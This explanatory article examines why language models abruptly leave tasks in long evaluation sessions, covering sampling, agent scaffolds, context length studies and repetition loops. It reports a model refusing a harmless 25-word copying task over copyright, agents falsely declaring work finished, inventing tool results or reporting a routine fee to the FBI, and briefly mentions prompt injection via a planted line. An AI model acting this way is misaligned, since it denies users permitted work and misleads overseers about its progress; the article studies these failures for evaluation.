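# Abrupt off-task outputs in long AI evaluation sessions and what they indicate

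## What is an abrupt off-task output?

An abrupt off-task output is a message in which a language model, partway through a task, suddenly stops working on it and writes something else, such as the same phrase over and over, a goodbye, a warning about a nonexistent emergency, or a passage on an unrelated subject. Evaluators see these messages mostly in long tests, where a model uses software tools for hours without human intervention. They run these tests to learn what a model can do and how it tends to behave, but it is far from obvious what a goodbye in message 900 indicates about either. Understanding why requires knowing how a model produces text and what the software around it does with that text.

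### How a model writes

A language model writes in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. The *Glossary* from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, puts a token at about 3.5 English characters. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of a text from what comes before it, then train it further to follow instructions. To write a message, the model takes all the text so far, computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token and adds it to the text. It repeats these steps roughly 500 times for a 300-word message. The procedure never deletes a token, so an odd word becomes part of the input for every word after it. *Context Rot* (2025), from the retrieval company Chroma, notes that "a model's output also belongs to its input".

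Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance enters the draw; a University of New Mexico teaching page describes it as how broadly the model samples from what it has learned. If token i has score z_i, its probability at temperature T is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose three candidate words have scores of 4, 2 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 87%, 12% and 2%. At 0.5, the top word's probability rises to 98%. At 2, it falls to 67%, while the least likely word's rises to 9%. As the temperature approaches 0, the top word's probability approaches 100%.

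Small probabilities add up over a long run. If each message had a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening with a word that leads away from the task, a session of 2,000 messages would have about an 18% chance of containing at least one. Setting the temperature to 0 removes the randomness from sampling, but the model will still write strange text if that is the likeliest continuation of a strange input. Chroma ran a copying test at temperature 0 and still got unrelated text. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) chose a temperature of 0.7 in *Beyond pass@1* because they wanted to measure how much repeated runs differ. Some models don't allow a lower setting. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* model card lists 1.0 as the only temperature that model accepts.

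For each new token, the network's attention mechanism assigns weights to the earlier tokens and combines information from them in proportion to those weights. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes a gradual loss of precision as the text grows. It counts n² pairwise relationships among n tokens, so a text ten times as long has a hundred times as many pairs. Training shapes the weights, and no separate rule guarantees that the task instruction gets more weight than the rest of the text. A 200-token instruction makes up less than 1% of a 30,000-token input, and in a long session most of the rest is the model's own earlier messages and the output of its tools.

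### The loop around the model

A model on its own only writes text. To let it act, evaluators use a scaffold, which is software that feeds the model its inputs, runs the tools it calls and manages the history. The model and scaffold together are called an agent. *ReAct Agent* documents a widely used agent design from Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body. A session with this design runs as follows.

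1. The scaffold sends the model a system message, which describes its role and tools, and a user message with the task instruction.
2. The model writes a message. This can hold hidden reasoning, visible commentary and a tool call, a request in a fixed format to run, say, a command on a test computer.
3. The scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to the history and sends the history back to the model, which writes its next message.
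4. If a message holds no tool call, the scaffold has nothing to run. It then inserts a continue prompt, which reaches the model as a user's message although no person wrote it. Inspect's default opens with "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement".
5. When the history nears the limit of what the model can take in, the scaffold can shorten it by compaction.
6. The session ends when the model submits its answer or reaches a limit on messages, tokens or time.

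The settings for the continue prompt affect what an evaluator later sees. Inspect's documentation describes a missing tool call as "typically an oversight", and by default the scaffold keeps prompting the model to continue. Khanal and colleagues allowed at most three such prompts before their scaffold ended the attempt. The same goodbye could therefore be the last line of one log and the start of several hundred exchanges in another, where the scaffold keeps sending the prompt and the model outputs another goodbye each time.

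The limit in step 5 is the context window, the maximum text a model can process at one step, including the message it is writing. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists 1 million tokens for the company's current models and 200,000 for its others. Instructions, tool descriptions, tool results and earlier messages all take up space in the window. Recent Claude models also keep hidden reasoning from earlier turns in the input by default, but the interface removes it for many older ones.

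Compaction replaces older parts of the history with a summary so that the rest fits in the context window. In Inspect, it starts by default when the input fills 90% of the window, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Compaction* page. A model writes the summary, and the system message and original instruction stay in place. Inspect also offers cruder methods, such as deleting all but the three most recent tool results or dropping the oldest fifth of the conversation. Anthropic warns that aggressive compaction can discard details that turn out to matter later.

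These methods change only the model's input. The scaffold keeps the complete history of instructions, model messages, tool calls and tool results, and the transcript is the full log of that history. A person reading the transcript may therefore see pages that the model no longer had when it wrote the puzzling message.

### Long sessions and long contexts

A long session does not imply a long context, so context growth may not explain a late failure, though people often say it does. Suppose a session runs for 2,000 steps and each step adds 500 tokens of messages and tool results, for a total of a million tokens. If the scaffold passes on only the latest 30,000 tokens, the model sees only the last 60 steps, and its input is the same length at step 1,900 as at step 100. If the model says goodbye at step 1,900, the cause cannot be that its input had grown since step 100, although the content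 of that input may have changed a great deal.

Conversely, a session can have a very long context but only one step, as when a model receives a 400,000-token archive and one question about it.

Token totals can obscure the difference because they often count the same text each time the model rereads it. In the imagined session, the model reads close to 60 million tokens while producing one million. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a simulated vending-machine business, reports about 25 million tokens for runs of at most 2,000 messages with a 30,000-token window, presumably also because of rereading. The model's advertised window is only an upper limit. If the scaffold sends 30,000 tokens to a model that can accept a million, the model works from 30,000.

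### A working definition

A message counts here as an abrupt off-task output if it passes three tests:

- It does not serve the task, even clumsily.
- The change is sudden: the session went from on-task to off-task work within one message or a few.
- Nothing new in the input asked for it.

In an invented session, an agent has to find out why a payroll program crashes every night. Up to message 240, it reads logs and tries repairs. The repair at message 180 is mistaken because the agent confidently blames a database that works. The tool result at message 241 is an ordinary "permission denied" error. In message 242, the agent thanks the whole team for a wonderful journey, wishes everybody luck and calls no tool. The scaffold inserts a continue prompt, and the agent repeats the farewell in slightly fewer words in message 244. After another prompt, it gives a recipe for lentil soup in message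 246. After a third prompt, it goes back to the logs in message 248.

Message 180 is wrong, but it is an attempt at the task. Message 242 passes all three tests. Thanking the team does nothing to find the crash, and the agent was working normally two messages earlier. The permission error was new, but the agent should have tried another route or reported the obstacle. If it had written that it lacked access and needed somebody to grant it, the message would have been on-task, with or without a tool call. The second farewell and the soup are also off-task, since the continue prompts before them were requests to work on the payroll program, but they are not further abrupt shifts because the agent was already off task. An evaluator would record one episode, beginning at 242 and ending by 248.

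If a file that the agent opened just before message 246 had contained the line "reply with a soup recipe", the recipe would have been obedience to planted text, which security researchers call prompt injection. Evaluators therefore have to check for new requests in the input the model actually received. If a compaction summary had garbled the assignment, a reasonable reply might look inexplicable to someone who read only the transcript.

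These criteria don't set a sharp boundary. "A few messages" is a convention, and whether a hopeless action still serves the task sometimes depends on how charitably one interprets it.

### The forms it takes

Repetition is the easiest form to recognise. The model writes the same phrase or makes the same tool call again and again. Repetition alone doesn't make an output off-task, since an agent that checks every minute whether a download has finished is still on task.

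Unrelated text can be fluent prose on another subject or meaningless characters such as rows of hyphens. A single output can be both unrelated and repetitive. In Chroma's copying test, for example, one small model produced text about needing "to take a break" and maybe going to the beach, then repeated it.

In a farewell or resignation, the model declares the work over when it is not. In one transcript reviewed by the UK AI Security Institute, a model wrote, "Thank you for your participation, and goodbye!" An honest report that a task is impossible can look similar. To tell them apart, a reader can check whether the stated obstacle exists and whether the message contains useful information about it.

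In an invented crisis, the model treats an ordinary event as an emergency. An agent running a vending machine in Backlund and Petersson's simulation reported its routine $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. The run had been building towards that report for well over a hundred messages, so it is a doubtful example of an abrupt shift, though it seems sudden when quoted alone.

The remaining form is content from another task, as when an agent that should be repairing a program answers an exam question it was never given. In this case, an evaluator would want to rule out a mix-up in the evaluation software before drawing any conclusion about the model.

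### Neighbouring failures and unsettled names

A refusal does not count as off-task here, because it responds to the task by declining it. A refusal can also come from a provider's content filter cutting off the response, and Inspect has an option to retry when that happens. Gradual drift does not count either, because it involves no sudden change. An agent that moves over 200 messages from repairing a program to tidying its comments to redesigning it may end up far from its assignment without any single message that marks the departure.

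The literature has no agreed name for abrupt off-task outputs. Each term in use covers only some of them and also includes some related behaviours.

| Term | Source | What it covers | Fit with the definition above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meltdown | Khanal and colleagues | A turn from coherent, if incorrect, work to looping, self-contradiction or made-up tool results | Close, though an agent can contradict itself while still working on the task |
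| Derailment | Backlund and Petersson | Runs that fail through misread delivery dates, forgotten orders or "meltdown" loops | Partial, because a misread date is an ordinary mistake |
| Non-attempt | Chroma | Empty outputs, remarks without an attempt, refusals and random text | Random text fits best; refusals do not |
| Soft refusal | UK AI Security Institute | Ceasing to engage after a first attempt, for instance by calling the task impossible or asking the user for help | Farewells fit; a request for information that really is missing does not |

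Rates published under these names are therefore not comparable. For example, a non-attempt rate of 3% might include only refusals and no off-task outputs.

### A lasting state, a chance event or an outside fault

An evaluator most wants to know whether such an output is a symptom of a lasting state, a chance event, or the result of a fault outside the model. In an ordinary test, the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, do not change during the session. Only text carries over from one message to the next, including the history, any summary of it, and any notes the agent saved and later reads back. A lasting state must therefore be a tendency in the weights that certain situations bring out, or a feature of the accumulated text, such as a history so full of reported failures that more talk of failure is the most likely continuation.

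If the output was a chance event, the model drew an unlikely token and continued from it, and few of a hundred reruns from the same input would produce the same goodbye. An outside fault means the scaffold gave the model faulty input, such as half an instruction or a tool result from a different session. The reply may make sense given that input.

These explanations can also follow one another in a single episode. For example, an unlucky draw may produce one farewell, which stays in the history. The scaffold replies with a continue prompt, and the model says goodbye again. After ten such rounds, another goodbye may well be the most probable thing for the model to write. Chance would then explain message 242, and the accumulated text would explain message 262, so investigators have to establish the cause of the first odd message separately from the cause of the later ones.

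## Does a longer context make a model leave its task?

Models make more mistakes as their input grows, and several independent groups have measured the effect. There is much less evidence that length makes them leave a task altogether, although evaluators often blame long inputs for strange messages late in a session. The clearest examples of models abandoning a task come from inputs that repeat one word thousands of times, and the repetition explains them better than the length does.

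### Chroma's tests

Tests with longer inputs often have more complicated questions too. In July 2025, Chroma published tests that kept the task the same and varied only the amount of text. The 18 models tested included versions of GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3.

In the largest group of tests, Chroma hid one sentence in a long collection of essays or research papers and asked a question that the sentence answered. It used eight input lengths, up to the maximum each model accepted, and eleven positions for the sentence. Accuracy fell as the input grew, but the models nearly always tried to answer. Chroma counted 69 refusals to attempt the task in 194,480 calls, or 0.035%. In another test, models answered questions about chat histories of about 113,000 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly replied to one question that the history did not give the necessary dates, but its reply still addressed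 the question.

The off-task outputs came from a seemingly trivial test in which Chroma asked each model to reproduce a text exactly. Each text repeated a single word many times, with one different word somewhere in it, such as "apples" among hundreds of copies of "apple". Seven word pairs with 1,090 variations each gave 7,630 prompts for a model that could handle them all. The texts ran from 25 to 10,000 words. Chroma set the temperature to 0 and turned hidden reasoning off or set it to its minimum. It scored each copy by the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn it into the original, adjusted for length.

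Every model copied less accurately as the text grew. Many of the errors were unsurprising, such as putting the one different word in the wrong place or repeating the common word until the model reached its output limit. Other outputs had little or nothing to do with the task. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, sometimes produced these when the text reached about 5,000 words. It wrote about taking a break and perhaps going to the beach when given 5,000 words of "golden" with one "Golden" among them. This model did not attempt 4.21% of its tasks. That average may understate the rate for longer texts, because only about 300 of the 1,090 variations had 5,000 words or more. If all the non-attempts were among those, the rate there would be around 15%.

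The Gemini models began to produce words absent from the input at about 500 to 750 words. Given 10,000 words of "orange" with one "run", Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote "orange" three times and then something like the web address of a 2021 news story about sheriff's deputies in Orange County, California. The model started the task and left it within a single message. But some words absent from the input are copying errors rather than departures from the task. GPT-4.1 nano sometimes wrote "san Francisco" with a small s.

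Claude Opus 4 refused 2.89% of the time and GPT-4.1 2.55%, mostly on texts of about 2,500 words or more. These refusals do not count as off-task outputs, and length was not always the reason for them. For example, Claude Opus 4 declined to copy a 25-word text, the shortest length in the test. The text was "San Francisco" repeated 24 times with one "sf", and the model cited a risk of reproducing copyrighted material.

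Chroma excluded non-attempts from its accuracy scores and reported their frequency separately. This matters for estimates of capability because the published curves describe only the attempts. Chroma also left out GPT-3.5 Turbo because a content filter blocked 60.29% of that model's outputs.

This test cannot isolate input length, because the required output and the number of repetitions grow with it. The hidden-sentence test is a useful but imperfect comparison. Its inputs were often far longer, but the text was varied and the answers were short, and refusals to attempt the task were roughly a hundred times rarer than Qwen3-8B's non-attempts. The model that graded those answers may have marked unrelated replies as wrong answers instead of non-attempts. Still, if long input alone caused passages about the beach, the hidden-sentence test should have produced many more of them.

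Chroma also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells retrieval, which selects relevant passages so that a model does not have to read everything, and customers have more reason to buy it if models handle long inputs badly. But the company published its code, and groups that do not sell retrieval have since found similar losses of accuracy.

### Tests on agents

*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tested seven models as agents on office tasks, such as compiling an exam timetable from a course website and emails. The instructions stayed the same while the amount of data in the simulated workplace grew from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Each model made 75 attempts at each size. The table gives the percentage that succeeded.

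| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96 | 84 | 34 | 15 |
| GPT-5.2 (medium reasoning) | 72 | 60 | 39 | 21 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64 | 40 | 21 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79 | 61 | 11 | 7 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 69 | 43 | 20 | 5 |
| GLM-4.7 | 76 | 43 | 11 | 5 |
| Kimi K2 | 75 | 39 | 8 | 3 |

These steep declines support Chroma's general finding on newer models. However, in the failures that Zeng and colleagues describe from the transcripts, the agents worked on the right task but did it badly. One agent had to find certain products in a shop's catalogue. It fetched the first 100 of more than 200, found none that qualified and stopped. Another changed the column names in a file despite an explicit instruction not to. A third read a vibration measurement of 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46. None of the failure types that Zeng and colleagues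 list involves unrelated text.

The declines also have causes besides length. A larger catalogue takes more steps to search, so the same instruction requires more work. When a history exceeded a model's context window, the scaffold dropped the oldest part, which may have included the instruction. Claude Opus 4.5 had a window of 200,000 tokens, so its score at the largest size may partly reflect this missing text.

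An experiment with web agents came closer to showing models leaving their task. In *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025) split each of 56 web tasks into two parts. The second part depended on the first, as when a user asks for hotels near an airport and later for restaurants "near that airport". Between the parts, the researchers inserted records of unrelated tasks until the history reached between 25,000 and 150,000 tokens. They also left the browser on the last page of the last inserted task. GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 44.4% without the insertions to 2.7% at 150,000 tokens. The rate for o4-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, fell from 46.2% to 21.2%.

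Many agents got stuck in loops or wandered around the wrong website until they ran out of steps. Others carried on with the inserted task. In an example from Chung and colleagues, the user wants a park map from Six Flags in Mexico, but the agent keeps looking for restaurants on Yelp because the last record inserted into its history was a restaurant search and its browser was open on Yelp. The agent is off-task, but this isn't an abrupt shift, since it never began the second part. The example shows context contamination, in which irrelevant text or earlier errors stay in the input and influence what the model writes next.

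Two of the study's results suggest that length was not the main cause. The mix of loops, wandering and premature endings showed no clear trend as the history grew. When the researchers had the model summarize the relevant earlier steps and added the summary to the history, three of the four models did better at 150,000 tokens. This made the input slightly longer, so the improvement must have come from the summary's content.

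Later reviews repeat these findings, which can make the evidence look broader than it is. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on agent failures, attributes the web agents' failures mainly to lost objectives and loops "rather than to outright retrieval failure". The original figures don't support such a clear distinction. Depending on the model, the agent failed to get back to the right website in 40% to 72% of runs, and Chung and colleagues classify all of those runs as retrieval failures. In many runs, the agent lost its objective because it didn't retrieve the earlier details that defined that objective.

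### A theory in which longer inputs keep a model on topic

A mathematical analysis seems to point the other way. Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez (2025), in *Dynamics of Spontaneous Topic Changes in Next Token Prediction with Self-Attention*, proved that in a simplified network, and under certain conditions, changes of topic become less likely as the input grows. Their network has a single attention layer, while commercial models stack many. It scores each candidate for the next token by multiplying the number of times the token appears in the input, n, by the attention weight of each appearance, a:

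score of token i = n_i × a_i

The weights reflect priorities that the network learned in training. The authors describe these priorities with token-priority graphs, in which arrows connect tokens. Each possible last token of an input has its own graph. For every training example whose input ends in that token, the graph has an arrow from the correct next token to each token in the input. If a path of arrows leads from "crash" to "log" and none leads back, "crash" has the higher priority. If paths run in both directions, the two have equal priority. A topic is a complete set of these graphs.

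Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez define a change of topic by comparing two networks, one trained only on topic A and one trained on topics A and B. Both receive an input from topic A. The mixed network keeps the topic if it picks a token that the topic-A network also ranks first. The input is ambiguous if the mixed network ranks the topic-A network's first choices equal with other tokens and picks one of the others. Any other pick is a change of topic. This definition concerns a single next token, which is much narrower than an agent leaving its task.

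The paper's appendix includes a numerical example, given here with words in place of its abstract tokens. Suppose the input is "crash log log log" and "crash" has the higher priority. The topic-A network gives "crash" a weight of 0.70 and each "log" 0.10. The scores are 0.70 and 3 × 0.10 = 0.30, so it picks "crash". In the mixed network, the weights are 0.40 and 0.20, which give scores of 0.40 and 3 × 0.20 = 0.60, so it picks "log" and the topic changes. Training on both topics kept the weights in the same order but narrowed the gap between them enough for the three appearances of "log" to outscore the single "crash".

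Theorem 3 generalises the example. A change of topic can occur only if some lower-priority token appears in the input more often than each of the highest-priority tokens. A highest-priority token has the largest weight per appearance in both networks, so if it also appears at least as often as any other token, no other token can score higher. Meeting this condition does not guarantee a change, because with the topic-A network's weights, "log" outnumbers "crash" three to one and still scores lower.

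Theorem 4 shows that the probability of a change of topic approaches zero as the input grows, provided that tokens are drawn independently at random from a fixed set and every highest-priority token is more likely to be drawn than any lower-priority one. For example, if "crash" has the highest priority and each draw gives "crash" with a probability of 60% and "log" with 40%, "log" outnumbers "crash" about 32% of the time in a five-word input, about 2% of the time in 101 words, and less than one time in a billion in 1,001 words. If the probabilities were reversed, the theorem would not apply, and a longer input would make it almost certain that "log" outnumbers "crash". The theorem also shows that having more tokens share the highest priority does not make it more likely that a lower-priority token outnumbers them all.

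The result applies to very long inputs, and the rate of topic changes need not rise or fall steadily as inputs get longer. In simulations, the mixed network changed topic on none of the 4-token inputs, 1.4% of the 16-token inputs, 0.34% of the 128-token inputs and none of the 512-token inputs.

Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez then looked for the same pattern in GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-V3. They took 100 research papers and gave each model the opening 10 to 150 words of an abstract to continue. One version of the prompt also contained three excerpts from the same paper, and another added three excerpts from an unrelated paper. They measured how similar the two continuations were, assuming that a model that changes topic would write something quite different when given the unrelated excerpts. Similarity tended to rise with the length of the opening. An appendix extends the openings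 to 1,210 words for 50 of the papers, and similarity rose there too, though only slightly for DeepSeek-V3.

This is weak evidence about long sessions. Each excerpt had 800 tokens, so the excerpts made up nearly all of the input when the opening was 10 words long, and even the longest prompts probably stayed below 7,000 tokens. The trend could also have a more ordinary explanation. When a model has seen more of an abstract, there are fewer ways to continue it, so two continuations will be more alike whether or not the model tends to change topic. The test measures how much an unrelated document influences the continuation, so it might not detect a sudden farewell.

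### Whether the two results conflict

The theorems and Chroma's results are compatible, because Chroma's prompts probably don't meet the conditions of Theorem 4. Each prompt began with about ten words of instruction, followed by up to 10,000 words that were nearly all the same word, such as "apple". If any word of the instruction has a higher priority than "apple", then "apple" is a lower-priority token that far outnumbers it, as Theorem 3 requires for a change. A word drawn at random from the prompt would almost always be "apple", so the condition in Theorem 4 fails. Lengthening such a prompt increases the imbalance.

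However, the theory still can't explain the output about the beach. It assumes that the correct next token always appears somewhere in the input, and the network gives every absent token a score of zero. The theory might explain why a model never stops writing "apple", which Chroma often saw, but it can't explain how a prompt that contains only "golden" and a short instruction leads to a sentence about fresh air.

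*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) offers a better explanation for wholly new text. In the open models they examined, the first token of an input normally attracts far more attention than the others. An early layer marks it as the first, and a few neurons in a later layer amplify the mark. In Llama 2, the early layer recognises the first token because it has no other token to attend to. A long run of identical tokens has much the same effect on that layer, so it marks the repeats as first tokens too.

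As a word is repeated, the instruction before it receives a smaller share of the model's attention. Yona and colleagues prove that as the number of repeats grows without limit, the network's internal representation of the last repeat approaches its representation of the word alone. The model is then in nearly the same position as if it had received one word and no task, and it can continue with almost anything. In one of their examples, a Llama 1 model that had received "poem" over and over began to write about social change in the 19th-century United States, then repeated that passage many times.

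When the researchers held the responsible neuron in Llama 2 at its ordinary value, the model stopped diverging on the repeated-word prompts they tried, and its scores on five standard benchmarks changed by less than one percentage point. This result is stronger evidence than a correlation between repetition and odd outputs. Divergence took about 450 repeats in a Llama 1 model and about 4,000 in a Llama 3 model. In Chroma's tests, unrelated text began in a similar range, roughly 500 to 5,000 words, but the models were different, so the match is only suggestive. Repeating some words, such as "dust", did not trigger divergence in Llama 2.

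An agent can end up with this kind of input even when its prompt is ordinary, because a repetition loop can fill its context with near-identical text.

### What length alone explains

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) came closest to isolating the effect of length in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They took short problems in arithmetic, coding and general knowledge, and put filler between the facts and the question. When the input was extended to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite the facts and question word for word in 970 of 1,000 cases, but its accuracy on the same problems fell by 24.2%. In another example, with 25,000 spaces between the facts and the question, the model correctly worked out that x2 equals 100, but three steps later concluded that it did not have the value of x2.

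The effect varied widely. With 30,000 spaces as filler, GPT-4o lost one percentage point on multiple-choice questions, and Gemini gained six on arithmetic problems. Claude 3.5's score on the multiple-choice questions fell from 82.2% to 14.6%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so many of its replies probably contained no usable choice. The accuracy figures do not show whether those replies were refusals, unfinished answers or something stranger. A run of spaces is also repetitive, so repetition rather than length could have caused the drop. Du and colleagues removed that ambiguity in another experiment by masking the filler so that the model could not attend to it. Accuracy still dropped, so the distance between the facts and the question was apparently enough to make the answers worse.

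The content of a context also makes a large difference, even at the same length. In Chroma's hidden-sentence test, models did better when the surrounding sentences were in random order than when they formed coherent essays. *AgentLongBench* (2026), which tests agents in simulated environments, reports that accuracy fell sharply in longer episodes but concludes that length alone does not explain the fall. Agents did worse when the answer was in dense tool logs, even when the total number of tokens was the same. *Signal-Driven Observation for Long-Horizon Web Agents* (2026) reports that web agents often take in 20,000 to 80,000 tokens of page description to choose a single click. It attributes their loops and loss of direction to irrelevant page text, and distinguishes this from running out of context.

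Context length therefore explains many ordinary failures. An agent with 200,000 tokens of history is more likely to miss a constraint, stop too early or misreport a number than the same agent with 8,000. If it writes a farewell or a soup recipe, long repetitive stretches or text left over from another task are more likely explanations than length alone.

How often current models produce unrelated text at a given length is still unknown. Zeng and colleagues tested models from late 2025 but scored each attempt only as a success or a failure, so their percentages would not distinguish an off-task output, such as a farewell, from an ordinary error, such as a wrong column name. Answering the question would require testing models on inputs of equal length but different content and counting off-task outputs separately.

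## How do repetition loops form, and what follows them?

A repetition loop forms because each copy of a phrase in a model's input makes another copy more likely. Researchers have measured this feedback in detail and can prevent or break many loops. They know less about what a model writes after a loop ends. In the loops they have traced line by line, the model stayed on the same problem and often started another loop. The demonstrated cases of repetition leading to unrelated text come from inputs that repeat a single word hundreds or thousands of times.

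### How a loop feeds itself

Repetition loops are an old problem in language models. In 2020, Holtzman and colleagues described models that produced dull, repetitive text when the software always chose the most likely continuation.

Suppose an agent has written "Let me check the log again" and then writes "Let me" a second time. Induction heads, the parts of its attention mechanism that Olsson and colleagues described in 2022, find the earlier "Let me" and raise the score of the word that followed it, "check". They help in ordinary work, such as copying a file name exactly. But if the agent finishes the repeated sentence, its input contains two copies, which makes a third more likely.

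The sampling settings can then prevent the model from leaving the loop. Many systems use top-p sampling, which keeps only as many of the most likely tokens as it takes to reach a total probability of, say, 0.9. When a single token reaches 0.9 alone, the software discards every alternative. If that happens at every token of the phrase, the model can only continue repeating it.

The table gives an invented example. The phrase has ten tokens, and for simplicity they all have the same probability.

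| Copies so far | Probability of each loop token | Chance of another full copy, all tokens allowed | Chance with top-p at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 11% | at most 31% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 43% | 100% |
| 3 | 0.95 | 60% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.99 | 90% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.999 | 99% | 100% |

After two copies, a model that can sample any token will probably leave the loop soon, but one using top-p sampling is already trapped. After ten copies, the sampling method hardly matters. If each copy had a 99% chance of being followed by another, the model would write about 99 more on average before leaving the loop.

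Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, measured how these probabilities rise. They gave 11 open models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters phrases repeated up to 200 times and recorded the probability of each next token. The typical token's probability passed 0.9 after a single copy. A loop locks only when its least certain token also passes 0.9. Depending on the model, it took between 5 and 71 copies for half of the sentences to lock. After 200 copies, the chance of getting anything other than the typical loop token was about 1 in 400 in Llama-3.2-3B and 1 in 66 million in Gemma-2-9B.

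A true lock matters less in practice than the theory suggests. Chen and Wang also had models write 360 structured texts, such as tables and lists of records, with a limit of 3,000 tokens. With its default settings, Qwen3-4B got stuck in a loop until it reached the limit in 59 of them. At the same temperature but without top-p or any similar cut-off, it still did so in 53.

Getting into a loop and staying in it are separate problems. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) shows that the probability of a loop lasting *n* steps is at most *p* × *q*ⁿ, where *p* is the chance of entering the loop and *q* is the chance of staying in it at each step. For a loop of 100 steps with a 20% chance of entry, this upper bound is about 7% if the chance of staying is 99% per step, and about 0.1% if it is 95%.

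They also tested whether a small change could prevent a loop. They generated 1,000 passages, found where each loop began, replaced the first two tokens there with other likely ones, and let the model continue. The share of looping passages fell from 5.9% to 0.7% with top-p sampling, and from 26.6% to 10.8% when the most likely token was always chosen. Because changing two tokens can prevent a loop, a loop in a single transcript is weak evidence about what the same model would do on a rerun.

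### What makes a model prone to loops

Repetitive training text is one cause of repetition loops. In 2023, Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on text sorted by how repetitive it was, and found that models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive output. They showed that the link was causal by blocking some of the attention to repeated words during training.

A much smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to find paths through a simple graph, with the option of going back to the start. When one in 1,000 training examples was an endless loop, the network went back to the start an average of 34 times per attempt at a low temperature, compared with 6 times without those examples. The probability of going back climbed towards 1 as a loop continued, but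 only when the training data included the endless loops.

Other researchers put more emphasis on the trained network itself. Vera Zúñiga compared 17 existing models in a September 2026 census, *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*. The census started each model from 96 random pairs of tokens, always took the most likely next token given only the last two, and counted how often the model ended up repeating one token forever. Among the models with roughly 150 million parameters that were trained on the same text collection, The Pile, Pythia got stuck from 43% of the starts, GPT-Neo from 5%, and RWKV and Mamba from none.

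The gap between Pythia and GPT-Neo held across sizes. Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters got stuck from 37% to 80% of the starts, while GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters did so from at most 5%. The larger GPT-Neo models reached the same token, a line break, about as often as Pythia did, but then produced something else.

Models of similar size trained on the same text can therefore differ in their tendency to loop. Pythia and GPT-Neo are both transformers, the standard design for language models, so that design can't explain the difference between them. Something else about the trained network matters, and Vera Zúñiga has not identified it.

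The census cannot show that training text is unimportant. It compares finished models, which also differ in how their developers trained them, and of the families trained on The Pile, only Pythia got stuck often. A Pythia model trained on a version of The Pile without near-duplicates got stuck almost as often as the original, but its training went through that smaller collection about one and a half times, so it still included repeated text. The test is also very different from a real session. When the models could use the last 16 tokens instead of 2, the effect disappeared in four of the six that Vera Zúñiga checked. Li and colleagues changed the training and observed the result, which gives stronger evidence about causes than comparing existing models.

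Sampling settings contribute as well, but they act on a tendency that the network already has. Reasoning models show this most clearly.

### Why loops returned with reasoning models

Loops became less severe as models grew and developers improved instruction-training data. Loops returned with reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on 60 problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if any 30-token sequence appeared in it at least 20 times.

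Distilled models learn from the outputs of a stronger model, their teacher. At temperature 0, DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models looped in 76% of responses with 1.5 billion parameters, 49% with 7 billion and 37% with 32 billion. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%. A student that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop no more than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in learning. Harder problems also caused more loops. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of attempts at the hardest problems and 13% at the easiest.

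They propose two ways in which learning errors could cause loops. Suppose a teacher takes the right next step 70% of the time and goes back to restate the problem 30% of the time. If the student cannot tell the right step from four wrong ones, it spreads the 70% over all five options, which gives each 14%. Restating is easy to learn and keeps its 30%. At temperature 0 the student always takes the likeliest option, so it restates the problem, faces the same choice and restates it again. In general, if the teacher restates with probability p and the student confuses n options, it will loop when

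p > (1 − p) / n

In the path-finding task built on these numbers, the small network succeeded in 5% of attempts at temperature 0. Guessing would have given 20%.

Loops can also arise when every option is easy to learn. Pipis and colleagues trained another network to choose among five equally good paths. It learned nearly equal probabilities, but 80% of the time it ranked the same path first on two consecutive visits, so it kept trying the same dead ends. Feedback from its own earlier choices cannot fully explain this, because its second-ranked path also stayed the same 60% of the time, even though the network never took that path at temperature 0.

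For *Circular Reasoning* (2026), Duan, Pang and colleagues wrote 700 problems that were more likely to produce loops, including long division, square roots to hundreds of digits, logic puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi. They separated loops of digits from loops of sentences. The table gives the percentage of responses with loops of sentences. The settings with higher temperatures also let the software choose from more candidate tokens.

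| Model | Temperature 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.4 | 44.9 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 45.4 | 36.0 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.3 | 10.4 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.6 | 4.3 | 0.9 |
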